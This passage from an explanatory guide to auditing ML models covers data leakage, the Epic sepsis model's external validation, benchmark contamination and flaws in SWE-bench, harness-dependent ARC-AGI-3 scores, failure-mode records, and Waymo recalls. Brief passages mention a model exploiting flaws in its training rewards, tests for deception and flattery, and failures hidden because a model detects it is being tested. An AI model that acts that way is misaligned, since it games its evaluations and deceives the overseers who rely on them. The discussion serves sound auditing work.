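| Defaults caught | 560 of 800 | 360 of 800 |
| Sensitivity | 70% | 45% |
| Precision | 46.7% | 36% |
| Accuracy | 91.2% | 89.2% |

Accuracy falls by only two percentage points, but the lender would miss more than a third of the defaults it expected to catch. A model retrained on the correct statuses might do better than 45%, because it would learn to rely on other details.

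The auditor's earlier check of 60 loan records against the application forms could have missed this. If staff had changed 2.4% of records, a random sample of 60 would contain none of them about 23% of the time. A more reliable check is to ask when someone last changed the value in each field the model uses, and to look for dates after the application.

In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan surveyed the literature and found leakage errors in 17 scientific fields. They then examined civil war prediction, where researchers believed that complex machine learning models far outperformed logistic regression, a much older statistical method. They selected 12 papers that had tested their models on separate data and shared all their code and data. Every paper that claimed a clear advantage for complex models had leakage. Once Kapoor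 and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models were not substantively better than logistic regression.

They could find the errors only because those 12 papers had shared everything. The study also suggests training a simple model on the same data as an easy check. If a complicated model does far better, the auditor should find out which fields account for the difference before believing it.

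### What outsiders found when they tested a sepsis model

Tests by people with no stake in the result are among the best evidence an auditor can find. A well-known example involves the sepsis warning model made by Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software to hospitals.

Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for the first version, based on studies at three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three independent studies, with a total cohort of 922,754, and found an AUC of 0.65, which is closer to chance (0.5) than to the top of Epic's range.

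*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external AUCs varied between hospitals from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. Epic's figures may therefore have been accurate for the places where it tested the model, but a hospital elsewhere could not tell from them where in that range it would fall.

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a study of two emergency departments in Houston, cites earlier research on admitted patients. In that research, the model missed two out of three patients with sepsis at standard alert settings (33% sensitivity), and about seven out of eight alerts were false (12% precision).

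Part of the disagreement can come from how researchers score the model, which issues new predictions throughout a hospital stay. Many studies score it once per patient, for example by taking the highest prediction of the stay, while others score every prediction. Scoring once per patient can give full credit for an alert that came too late to help. An auditor should also ask about the inputs. The first version used medication data, and if those included antibiotics that a doctor had ordered because they suspected sepsis, the model's predictions partly reflected the doctor's own judgement.

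Epic has since produced a second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92, a clear improvement. There were still problems with low precision, frequent alerts and performance that varied between institutions. The study advises each hospital to test the model on its own patients. The lender could similarly test a bought model on its own past loans before relying on the supplier's figures.

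### When the test is in the training data

Developers train language models on huge amounts of public text, which may include the questions and answers from benchmarks they later use to test the models. This form of leakage is called contamination.

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of AI coding ability. It consists of 500 real problems from public software projects. The model receives a bug description and the code from before the fix, and passes if its changes satisfy tests it cannot see. OpenAI published this version in August 2024 after software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from the original benchmark and removed flawed ones.

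In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, one of which is that many of the problems are flawed. Engineers examined 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Many of the hidden tests required a particular function name or a feature that the description never mentioned, so correct solutions failed. The 138 were among the hardest problems, so the percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark, but the flawed ones alone make up about 16% of its 500 problems.

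The other reason was contamination. OpenAI used one model to test what three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had memorized. Each could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem's wording for some problems. Google's model did so for one problem when given only its identification number. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company's reviewers considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model's written reasoning mentioned a setting that the hidden tests required but the problem description omitted.

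Flawed tests lower scores and contamination raises them, so a score of 80% could overstate or understate a model's ability. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* points out that OpenAI may also have had a strategic motive, because a contaminated benchmark can make rivals look better. This possible motive is a reason to check OpenAI's analysis, but the company published examples from its own model as well as its competitors', and others can repeat the test.

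OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. It later audited that one too, and in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* it estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. The best models' scores on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks were broken, models scoring 80% must have passed some of the broken ones, which is possible because some tests accepted incomplete fixes.

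An auditor reviewing a purchased language model should ask when each benchmark became public, when the supplier stopped collecting training data, and how it checked that data for overlap with the benchmarks. A private test set reduces the risk of contamination, but outsiders have to trust whoever runs it.

### One model with two scores

Even with sound test questions, the software around a model can change its score substantially. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on it with one test setup and 70.3% with another in November 2026.

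ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, describes the two setups in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which covers its tests of the previous model. The standard setup is the same for every company's models. Between moves, a model keeps only the notes it has chosen to write. The adapted setup uses the company's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and to condense long conversations. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in the adapted one.

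OpenAI had complained in July that the standard setup disadvantaged its models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed the effect of the same two features on GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported that François Chollet, who devised the benchmark, accepted such settings if they were available to all customers, but ruled out anything custom-made for ARC-AGI-3.

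Both of GPT-6.2 Astra's scores are legitimate. The 70.3% is for comparing models under equal conditions, while the 100% shows what a customer could get by using OpenAI's own features. The choice of setup can reverse a ranking. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, but Faisal reports that Claude leads on the standard setup with 81.2%. The results table has only one column for ARC-AGI-3, so someone copying a score from it into a governance record could easily lose track of which setup produced it.

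The record should also state how much reasoning the developers allowed the model. On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at its highest reasoning setting but 17.5% at the "low" one. On the adapted setup, it scored above 96% at every setting. A company that plans to run a model cheaply should ask for the score at the setting it will use.

The wording of test questions can have a similar effect. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, tested a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for stereotypes about Christian and Muslim men and women. They counted how often stereotyped words appeared in its answers and used 5% as the level at which an audit might raise a concern. All four groups exceeded 5% when they asked the model to continue a story, but none did when they asked it for a memo from a human resources department. An auditor who used only one of these requests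 could have truthfully reported a concern about every group or about none.

### Proposed formats for reporting tests

A model card can include test results but usually does not require all these details. Two groups of researchers have proposed separate documents for them.

Eval Factsheets, from researchers at Meta, is a form for describing a test or benchmark. It has 27 questions, some mandatory, in five parts: who made the test and when, what it measures, what data it uses, how it works, and how reliable it is. The form covers the sources of the test's questions and answers, the data splits, who or what judges the answers, and the risk of contamination. Several model cards could refer to the same factsheet, so developers wouldn't have to describe a popular benchmark each time.

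EvalCards describe one model's results. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) want developers to list the benchmark, metric and prompting method beside each score, along with the languages they tested and any outside risk assessments. They also want a published procedure for disputing a result that names the team that has to respond. Without one, an auditor who finds an error in a supplier's figures would often have nobody to send it to.

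Dhar and colleagues tried to fill in cards for three models using public documents. For Google's Gemini Flash 2.0, they found 13 benchmark scores but could not determine the metric or prompting method for any of them. The developers of Qwen3-4B-Base wrote in their release blog that training covered 119 languages, but did not make clear which ones they had tested. The developers of OLMo 2, an unusually open model, published most of what the card required, but they reported safety as a single average over six datasets, which could hide a bad result on one of them. All three models are now old, but the exercise is easy to repeat on a current one.

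There is little sign of uptake so far. Bordes and colleagues illustrated their format with three existing benchmarks, and neither paper reports that any other organisation has adopted its format. Dhar and colleagues say the usefulness of theirs "remains to be established through empirical validation". A new form could also be left as empty as many model cards. But an auditor can ask a supplier about the seven items used for the lender's figure without waiting for a standard. For a language model, the auditor can also ask about the prompts, the reasoning setting and the surrounding software.

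### Whether the test measures what the user needs

A score can be accurate, free of leakage and fully documented, and still be of little use for the decision at hand. The lender wants to lose less money on bad loans without turning away good customers. Suppose a missed default costs it $4,000 on average, and wrongly flagging a good borrower costs $300 in staff time and lost business. On the 10,000 test loans, the options compare as follows:

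| | Accuracy | Missed defaults | Good borrowers flagged | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Flag nobody | 92.0% | 800 | 0 | $3,200,000 |
| Version 2 as approved | 91.2% | 240 | 640 | $1,152,000 |
| Version 2 since April 2025 | 84.8% | 160 | 1,360 | $1,048,000 |

The most accurate option is the most expensive, and the least accurate is the cheapest. Lowering the threshold in April caught 80 more defaults and wrongly flagged 720 more good borrowers, or nine for each extra default. The change saves money if a missed default costs more than nine times as much as a false flag. The credit committee should have seen this calculation before anyone changed the setting. It might still have objected, because the lender's accounts don't include what a good borrower loses when refused a loan.

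The choice of test cases matters as much as the metric. All 10,000 test loans went to people the lender had accepted. The lender has no repayment records for the applicants it refused, who were probably riskier on average, but the model will have to judge people like them. The lender could fill part of this gap by buying data on how refused applicants repaid other lenders, if the contract allowed this use. Otherwise, the model card should state that the figures apply only to applicants who would have passed the old checks.

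For language models, the test often differs more from the job. ARC Prize itself says that the games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and definite goals and do not represent the complexity of the real world. If the lender bought a language model to read applicants' bank statements, a high score on puzzles or coding would not show how often the model mistook a loan repayment for a salary. Public benchmarks are still an easy way to rule out weak candidates, since a model that does badly on all of them is unlikely to be the best choice.

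To choose among the others, the lender needs its own test. Two employees could independently work out the monthly income from 500 past statements, settle any disagreements, and compare the results with each model's answers. If a model got 95% right, the 95% confidence interval would be about 93% to 97%, which is precise enough for most purposes. The lender should run the models with the prompts and settings it plans to use. It should also make sure that the supplier cannot train on the statements, because otherwise the same test may be unreliable for the next version.

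## Which failures are known, and how they were found

The lender's record has two sentences on limitations. The developers report "no critical failures" and slightly lower accuracy for applicants with short credit histories. The credit committee cannot act on either, because neither shows which applications staff should check by hand, how much money is at stake or whether anyone has tried to fix the problem.

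### What a usable entry contains

A failure mode is a specific way a model goes wrong. Its entry in the governance record needs a trigger, an effect and a frequency. It should also cover whom the failure harms, how anyone would notice it, what the organisation has done about it, and who accepted the remaining risk.

Suppose the auditor recalculates the results for the 1,000 test loans that went to applicants with less than two years of credit history, using the threshold in force since April 2025. Of the 80 who defaulted, version 2 flagged only eight. The developers could then write this entry:

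| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The applicant has less than two years of credit history |
| Effect | Version 2 does not flag a loan that later defaults |
| Frequency | 72 of 80 defaults in this group, or 72 in every 10,000 loans |
| Harm | The lender loses about $288,000 per 10,000 loans; borrowers take on debts they cannot repay |
| Detection | Recalculating test results by length of credit history; in live use, nothing shows until borrowers miss payments |
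| Action | Since 1 September 2025, staff have reviewed every application from this group |
| Remaining risk | The head of credit risk accepted it until 1 March 2026 |

Without a name and an end date in the last row, a temporary workaround can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

No test could contradict a limitation such as "the model may be inaccurate", because it is true of a model that errs once in a million cases and of one that errs half the time. The lender could instead write, "At the current threshold, version 2 flags fewer than one in five of the defaults among applicants with less than two years of credit history." An auditor can check that against the next year's loans. If the model flags 30 out of 80 such defaults, the statement is wrong and someone should find out why.

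Developers can write an entry before any harm occurs. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common way to report AI flaws, defines an incident as a real event that has caused harm, loss or a policy violation, and a hazard as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. A list of known failures should include hazards, which an incident log leaves out. The lender's developers could have found the problem with short credit histories before the model judged any live applications.

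### Where entries come from

The easiest place for developers to look for failures is the test set they already have. They can sort the model's errors by age, income, loan size or any other detail and look for groups with unusually many. If they compare 40 groups that the model treats equally well, about two will look different by chance at the usual 5% level, so they should confirm each finding on fresh loans.

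A model can be accurate overall and still make far more errors for some groups than for others. Brennen's *Five Key Lessons for Auditing AI* describes audits carried out between 2021 and 2023 by IQT Labs, part of an organisation that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. One audit covered FakeFinder, a tool that detects deepfakes using the most accurate models from a competition with more than 35,000 entries. One of those models was over six times more likely to wrongly flag a video as fake if it showed an East Asian face rather than a White one.

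The same audit found a failure that sorting would not have revealed. Every labelled deepfake in the competition's training data was made by face-swapping, and nobody had told the competitors. Many of the resulting models missed other kinds of deepfake. The auditors found this by comparing the tool's stated purpose with its training data. The limitation would not have mattered much if the tool's makers had advertised it as a face-swap detector.

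In a stress test, developers feed the model extreme, missing or contradictory inputs. The lender's scoring script replaces a missing income with the average, so a tester who deletes a low earner's income will probably see the predicted risk fall. If the live system does the same, low earners could improve their chances by leaving the income field empty.

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail, in the ways an attacker or a careless user might. Brennen's colleagues began each audit by assuming the tool was full of vulnerabilities. They attacked SkyScan, which photographs and labels aircraft, by faking GPS signals. That idea depended on one member's knowledge of hardware. While testing a language model, they found a flaw outside the model, which a list of only the model's own errors would omit. The flaw was in Jupyter, software many people use to run such models, and it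 let the team view or change hidden files.

Complaints and incident logs also reveal failures that occur after launch, but only those that people can recognise. A borrower whom the lender wrongly turns down sees only the refusal and can't tell that the model flagged them by mistake.

#### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which engineers have used since the late 1940s, works from the design and does not depend on observed errors. A team goes through a process step by step, lists the ways each step could go wrong, and rates each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection. A high detection rating means that existing checks would probably miss the failure. In the traditional method, the team multiplies the ratings to get a risk priority number:

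risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection.

Suppose the lender's team rates two failures. In the first, a software update reverses the flags, so the riskiest applications pass without review. The team scores it 9 for severity, 2 for likelihood and 8 for difficulty of detection, which multiply to 144. In the second, the model misreads the income of people paid weekly, and staff waste time reviewing good applications. Its scores are 4, 6 and 6, which also multiply to 144. A team that ranked failures by this number would give the two equal priority, although the first could cost the lender millions before anyone noticed.

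The ratings only rank failures. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product of the ratings has no clear meaning. The product is also easy to manipulate. If the team must act on anything above 100, it can avoid acting on the reversed flags by lowering their detection rating from 8 to 5, which reduces the product from 144 to 90.

The American and German car industry bodies, AIAG and VDA, dropped the risk priority number in their joint FMEA handbook of 2019. They replaced it with action priority, a table that gives most weight to severity, then to occurrence, then to detection. Scores of 9, 2 and 8 for severity, occurrence and detection give a high priority, while 4, 6 and 6 give a medium one. For a high priority, the team must find a way to reduce the risk or record why the existing controls are enough.

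The handbook's scales describe vehicles, so the lender would have to define its own. The method also finds only failures the team can think of, so an auditor should check who took part. Developers working without the staff who process applications could easily overlook people paid weekly.

### How to challenge "no known failures"

When a record lists no critical failures, the auditor should ask how many cases the developers tested, how they chose them and whether they defined "critical" before they saw the results.

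Even a clean result from a proper test has limits. If a model fails at a true rate p and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves reasonably plausible:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, a model with no failures in 300 tests could still have a true failure rate as high as about 1%. For a lender with 50,000 applications a year, that would mean up to 500 failures. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 tests without a failure.

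Many test sets contain fewer independent cases than they appear to. Suppose the lender tests a language model on 300 bank statements and finds no errors, but the statements use only ten layouts. If the model's failures depend entirely on layout, the lender has run only ten independent tests, and the model could still fail on about a quarter of all layouts. The rule also assumes that the checkers notice every failure. If they catch only half, the limit for 300 tests doubles to about 2%.

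The auditor can also check whether the list of known failures includes those that people inside the organisation already know about, for example by picking 50 complaints and 50 tickets from the developers' bug tracker and searching the list for each one. Unmatched tickets that developers closed as "won't fix" deserve particular attention, because someone accepted a failure without listing it.

Capture–recapture, a method biologists use to count animals, can give a rough estimate of how many failures are missing from the record. Suppose the developers list 20 failures, the auditor's own search finds 15, and five appear on both lists. The auditor's search found a quarter of the developers' failures. If it also found a quarter of all failures, there are about 15 × 4 = 60 in total. The real number is probably higher, because both sides tend to find the obvious failures.

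#### Incident databases

Public databases are most useful for a model the organisation has bought. The AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collect reports about any developer's AI. An auditor can search them for the supplier's name and for failures of similar products.

Finding no reported failures is weak evidence that a model has none, as the survey behind FLARE-AI shows. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, including those databases and the channels that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run. Only three allowed anonymous reports. Many researchers who found flaws did not know that suitable channels existed, and organisations that receive reports rarely pass them on.

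Reporting forms vary greatly in length, with seven fields in one and 53 in another. Most reporting systems collected only the model's name or left further details to an open-ended box, so an auditor often can't tell whether a report concerns the version under review. FLARE-AI lets a reporter fill in one form, with six required fields, and send it to several developers and databases at once.

### How much system cards disclose

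The long system cards for leading models contain many more failures than a typical model card. Mamirov and colleagues compared the documents for five leading models of late 2025, since overtaken by newer ones. OpenAI's GPT-5 document reported the most extensive safety tests, including attacks by several outside red teams and tests for deception and flattery. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 document covered the behaviour of the whole system in the most detail and included investigations of how the model exploited flaws in its training rewards. xAI's Grok 4.1 document focused on refusals, resistance to attack and dangerous uses.

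Those differences concern which topics the developers covered. A chapter on deception may describe a serious failure or only report a good average score, so an auditor still has to look for what triggers failures and how often they occur. Ordinary model cards often contain little about limitations at all, as the surveys of missing limitations sections showed. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) found that almost all of the recommended cards it covered discussed bias and limits on performance but lacked a comprehensive risk assessment. Some suggested that users carry out further assessments.

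Failures outside the model get less attention. If a chatbot reveals one customer's details to another, the cause may be a temporary store that kept the data too long, and testing the model alone would not reveal it. Sidhpurwala and colleagues found that most system cards leave out components such as access controls, logging and data retention. They want developers to update system cards with each release and record the hazards they have fixed, much as software companies do in change logs.

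*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) has separate indicators for whether a developer discloses major security incidents, whether it discloses misuse, and whether it explains how outsiders can report flaws. An auditor can ask a supplier about all three. But only the company knows how many failures it is aware of, so outsiders cannot work out what share of them it has published.

### Waymo's public failure record

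US law requires manufacturers to report vehicle safety defects, including software defects, to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which publishes the reports. So Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has a public failure record with dates, numbers of vehicles and fixes.

One of Waymo's 2026 recalls concerned freeway construction zones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again. On 8 June, its Safety Board decided to issue a recall.

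NHTSA's copy of the report shows that when Waymo first filed it on 17 June, the company described the remedy only in general terms and promised an update. Waymo supplied the details on 2 July. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them more weight relative to other hazards and slowed the car when it might be inside one. All 3,871 affected vehicles could travel on freeways without a driver.

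Measured against the seven fields of a usable entry, the July version is good but incomplete:

| Field | What Waymo reported |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Freeway construction zones, with two examples of how cars entered them |
| Effect | The car enters the zone and drives at speed |
| Frequency | 13 dated cases and unspecified "other events", but no number of freeway trips or miles |
| Harm | A greater chance of collisions, without identifying who is at risk |
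| Detection | Two internal committees reviewed the events; no explanation of how Waymo first learned of them |
| Action | Driving restrictions, new software and more remote assistance, with dates |
| Remaining risk | The Safety Board decided on the recall; nobody is named as approving the return to freeways |

The field for the cause is blank. Elsewhere in the report, Waymo attributes the defect to giving other hazards too much priority "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. These faults need different fixes, so an auditor would want to know how many of the 13 cases each one explained. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June but did not finish updating the vehicles until 29 June. An auditor would also ask whether cars without the update stayed off freeways in between, which the report does not specify.

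#### The failures that came back

The software did not end the problem. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo's cars were involved in eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Around the same time, a driver filmed a Waymo trying to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

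California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways starting 11 November. The state cited repeated entries into construction zones despite earlier corrective action (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo must show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes before it can return to California's freeways. It also stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets. The California halt was the second in the state in 2026 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

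On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One is for closed freeway lanes. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from that problem and was still working on a remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The other followed a collision at an intersection, where a car obeyed a police officer's signals before something blocked the officer from view. Waymo had finished the update for that recall on 6 November.

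Waymo's "construction zones" failure in June and its "closed freeway lanes" failure in November may be separate, or they may be one failure that Waymo never fully fixed. California's regulator saw a recurring problem. When a new entry resembles a closed one, an auditor should ask why the developers did not reopen the old entry, because a list of separate, fixed failures looks better than a single recurring failure.

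Waymo's school bus recall raises the same doubt about whether a failure reported as fixed has been fixed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes the failure precisely. A car that had stopped, or was stopping, for a school bus would move off while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo completed the software update in November 2025. According to The Robot Report, the Austin school district had recorded 19 illegal passings that school year, five of them after Waymo told the district that updates would solve the problem. Further incidents occurred in Austin in January 2026, and the NTSB, the federal body that investigates transport accidents, opened an investigation into them.

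On 9 November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the update had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it has had no school bus citation since March. That is encouraging, but a car can pass a bus illegally without being cited. For any entry marked as fixed, the auditor should ask for results from after the fix, including how many times the model met the trigger.

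Outsiders found some of these failures. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists media reports as the reason the agency opened its original school bus investigation.

Waymo can also act on very little evidence. On 20 April 2026, a single empty car detected floodwater on a 40 mph road, slowed down and drove into it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) shows that on that same day Waymo restricted driving where such floods were likely, and that it decided on a recall four days later. In the construction case, eight weeks passed between the first event and the decision to recall, although Waymo restricted freeway driving in the meantime. An auditor would ask what rule, if any, Waymo uses to decide when an event requires a recall.

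### Why developers stay silent, and how to protect reporting

A written entry can help a claimant prove that the company knew about a fault. It can also lose the company sales, because a rival with a shorter list looks safer. Rivers reports Waymo's claim that its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. A company with several recalls could have a crash rate that low, but a buyer who only counted recalls would rank it below a company that reported nothing.

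*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges that developers may disclose selectively. It proposes making the model card, usage policy and licence consistent, which should make selective disclosure harder to sustain. But all three can be consistent and still omit the same failure. Its other suggestions, including outside audits and independent tests, are more promising because they bring in evidence the developer did not choose.

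Aviation offers a model for protecting people who report mistakes. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for pilots, air traffic controllers and others. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents. NASA removes names before publishing reports. These protections give people a reason to describe mistakes that no one else saw.

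The main objection to such protection is that a company might report a fault, keep selling the product and then claim immunity when someone gets hurt. Most of that problem can be avoided by protecting the person who reports the fault while still holding the company responsible for it. An engineer at the lender should be able to report a failure without risking their job, but the lender should still have to fix it or explain why it has not.

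Auditors can give developers more reason to be honest by treating a failure they knew about but didn't list as more serious than one they listed.

An empty list will also make managers' legal position worse if emails or closed tickets later show that they knew about a failure. Leaving a failure off the list offers the lender little protection, because its complaints and tickets already contain much of the evidence.

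### What the list cannot cover

Even an honest list contains only failures that someone has imagined or noticed. Very rare failures may not appear in any practical number of tests. Others arise only when conditions change after approval, or stay hidden because the model detects that it is being tested.

Some failures go unrecorded even when they are common. The lender has no repayment records for refused applicants, so it cannot tell which of them would have repaid but were turned down by staff because of a false flag. Those applicants have little reason to suspect the model. To measure how often this happens, the lender could approve a small random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse, accept the extra losses and see how many repay.

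## How the model behaves when conditions differ from training

In its record, the lender claims that performance "remained stable throughout testing" and promises retraining "if conditions change", but the developers never tested the model on data from a later period or on new kinds of customer. An auditor who wants to know what the model would do in a new region, or after a rise in interest rates, has to look for other tests and find out how soon the lender would notice the change.

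### Three kinds of shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use. Let x stand for an applicant's details and y for the outcome, default or repayment. Let p describe the training data and q the data in use, so that p(x) is how common those details were in training and p(y | x) is the probability of each outcome for someone with those details. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives these definitions:

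- In covariate shift, the inputs change but their relation to the outcome does not: q(x) ≠ p(x), while q(y | x) = p(y | x).
- In prior probability shift, the outcome rate changes but the people with each outcome look the same as before: q(y) ≠ p(y), while q(x | y) = p(x | y).
- In concept shift, the relation between inputs and outcome changes but the inputs do not: q(y | x) ≠ p(y | x), while q(x) = p(x).

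The lender would cause covariate shift by advertising to students. Its applicants would become younger, but a 22-year-old with a given income and debts would default as often as before. The model could still predict each applicant's risk correctly if it had learned from enough similar people.

For prior probability shift, suppose a rival takes away a third of the lender's good borrowers, with the same proportion lost from every type. The default rate rises from 8% to about 11.5%. Sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but the predicted risks are now too low, because the odds of default have risen by half for everyone. An applicant with a predicted risk of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, now has odds of 1.5 to 4, a risk of about 27%. Developers who know the new default rate can correct every prediction by multiplying its odds by 1.5.

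A rise in interest rates could cause concept shift. Applicants would give the same answers on the form as before, but those with large variable-rate debts would default more often. The developers could not correct for this until they found out which applicants were defaulting more often and by how much.

Real events usually combine these changes. A recession brings in different applicants, raises the default rate and changes which debts are risky. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes that researchers like to assume pure covariate or pure prior probability shift, partly because this keeps the mathematics manageable. It adds that critics have found these assumptions insufficient for common tasks. If the developers assumed that only the mix of applicants would change, the auditor should ask what evidence supports that.

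Sometimes the training data contain no earlier relation between inputs and outcomes to compare with the new one. If the lender has never issued a loan above $30,000 and begins offering $60,000, its training data contain nothing about how such borrowers behave. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of concept shift is ill-defined when new inputs fall outside the training range. An auditor can check for such inputs by comparing each field's lowest and highest values in the training data with those in recent applications.

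The terms in governance records are looser. GAO uses "data drift" for changes in the input data and "model drift" for changes in the relationship between inputs and "prediction outputs". Taken literally, this means an unaltered model cannot have model drift, because the same inputs still produce the same predictions. An auditor who sees "model drift" in a record should check whether the organisation compares predictions with real outcomes or only with earlier predictions.

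### Turning "if conditions change" into a commitment

| Question | The lender's record | An answer that someone could check |
|---|---|---|
| Which conditions did the developers assume? | Nothing | Existing regions, loans up to $30,000, unemployment below 7% |
| Which departures did they test? | Nothing | Results on 2024 loans, on each region in turn, and with incomes cut by 10% |
| What does the lender monitor? | "The model", monthly | Named inputs, the share of applications flagged, and early missed payments |
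| What triggers action? | "If conditions change" | The model flags fewer than 15% or more than 25% of applications for two months running |
| Who can switch the model off? | Nobody named | The head of credit risk or a deputy, within one working day |

GAO gives public auditors questions to ask on most of these points, including what the developers assumed about the operating environment. It says that the acceptable range of drift should be based on a risk assessment, and that auditors should review the statistical tests behind it. The lender should set its range before anyone sees the monitoring results, because people may be tempted to widen it when a popular model has just drifted outside it.

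How often a model needs monitoring depends on how fast the conditions it works in can change. GAO contrasts recognizing objects in images, which change slowly, with identifying phishing emails, whose senders adapt to avoid detection. Loan applicants probably fall somewhere in between. Most don't know how the model works, but fraudsters and loan brokers have reasons to learn.

The power to switch off a model is useful only if the organisation can work without it. The lender receives about 200 applications per working day. If each takes 20 minutes to review by hand, it needs about nine full-time reviewers. A lender with three reviewers would probably leave a failing model running, regardless of its policy.

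### Tests under changed conditions

An out-of-time test measures a model's performance on data from a later period than its training data. Federal Reserve guidance mentions it as one way to test a model during development. The lender's auditor can run this test without retraining the model. Loans from the first half of 2024 were not used to build version 2, and by the middle of 2025 they had all completed their first twelve months. Suppose 400 of those borrowers defaulted and version 2, at its original threshold, flagged 248 of them. Its sensitivity would be 62%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 57% to 67%, compared with 70% on the random test set. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

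An out-of-site test uses data from a place that the developers left out of training. A lender with eight regions can train a copy of the model on seven, test it on the eighth, and repeat this for each region. The worst of the eight results is a better guide than their average to how the model might do in a ninth region.

A drop in such a test does not by itself show how much damage the shift did, because the new place may simply be harder. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) make this point in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets for studying distribution shift. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, for example, which makes individual wheat heads harder for any model to pick out. They recommend comparing two models on data from the new place, one that has trained on such data and one that has not. Suppose the lender's model is 91% accurate at home and 84% accurate in a new region, and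 a model that has also trained on loans from that region reaches 86% there. The shift then accounts for about two of the seven points lost, which retraining would recover. The other five reflect borrowers who are harder to predict.

Developers can simulate conditions that have not occurred yet. The lender could cut every applicant's income by 10% and count how many more the model flags. This shows how the model responds to poorer applicants, but not whether the response is right, because nobody knows which of the simulated borrowers would default. To test that, the developers also have to assume new default rates. If defaults doubled to 16% and the model still caught 80% of them, the lender would miss 320 per 10,000 loans instead of 160, which at $4,000 each would cost an extra $640,000. This estimate depends on sensitivity staying at 80%. Koh and colleagues also warn that resistance to artificial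 changes may not carry over to real ones. They cite image models that performed well on corrupted pictures but not on pictures from another dataset.

### How much performance falls

Koh and colleagues trained standard models of the time on each of their ten datasets and measured them on familiar and changed data. Four of the results were:

| Task | What changed | Familiar data | Changed data |
|---|---|---:|---:|
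| Finding tumour tissue on slides | A new hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Completing method and class names in code | New software projects | 75.4% | 67.9% |
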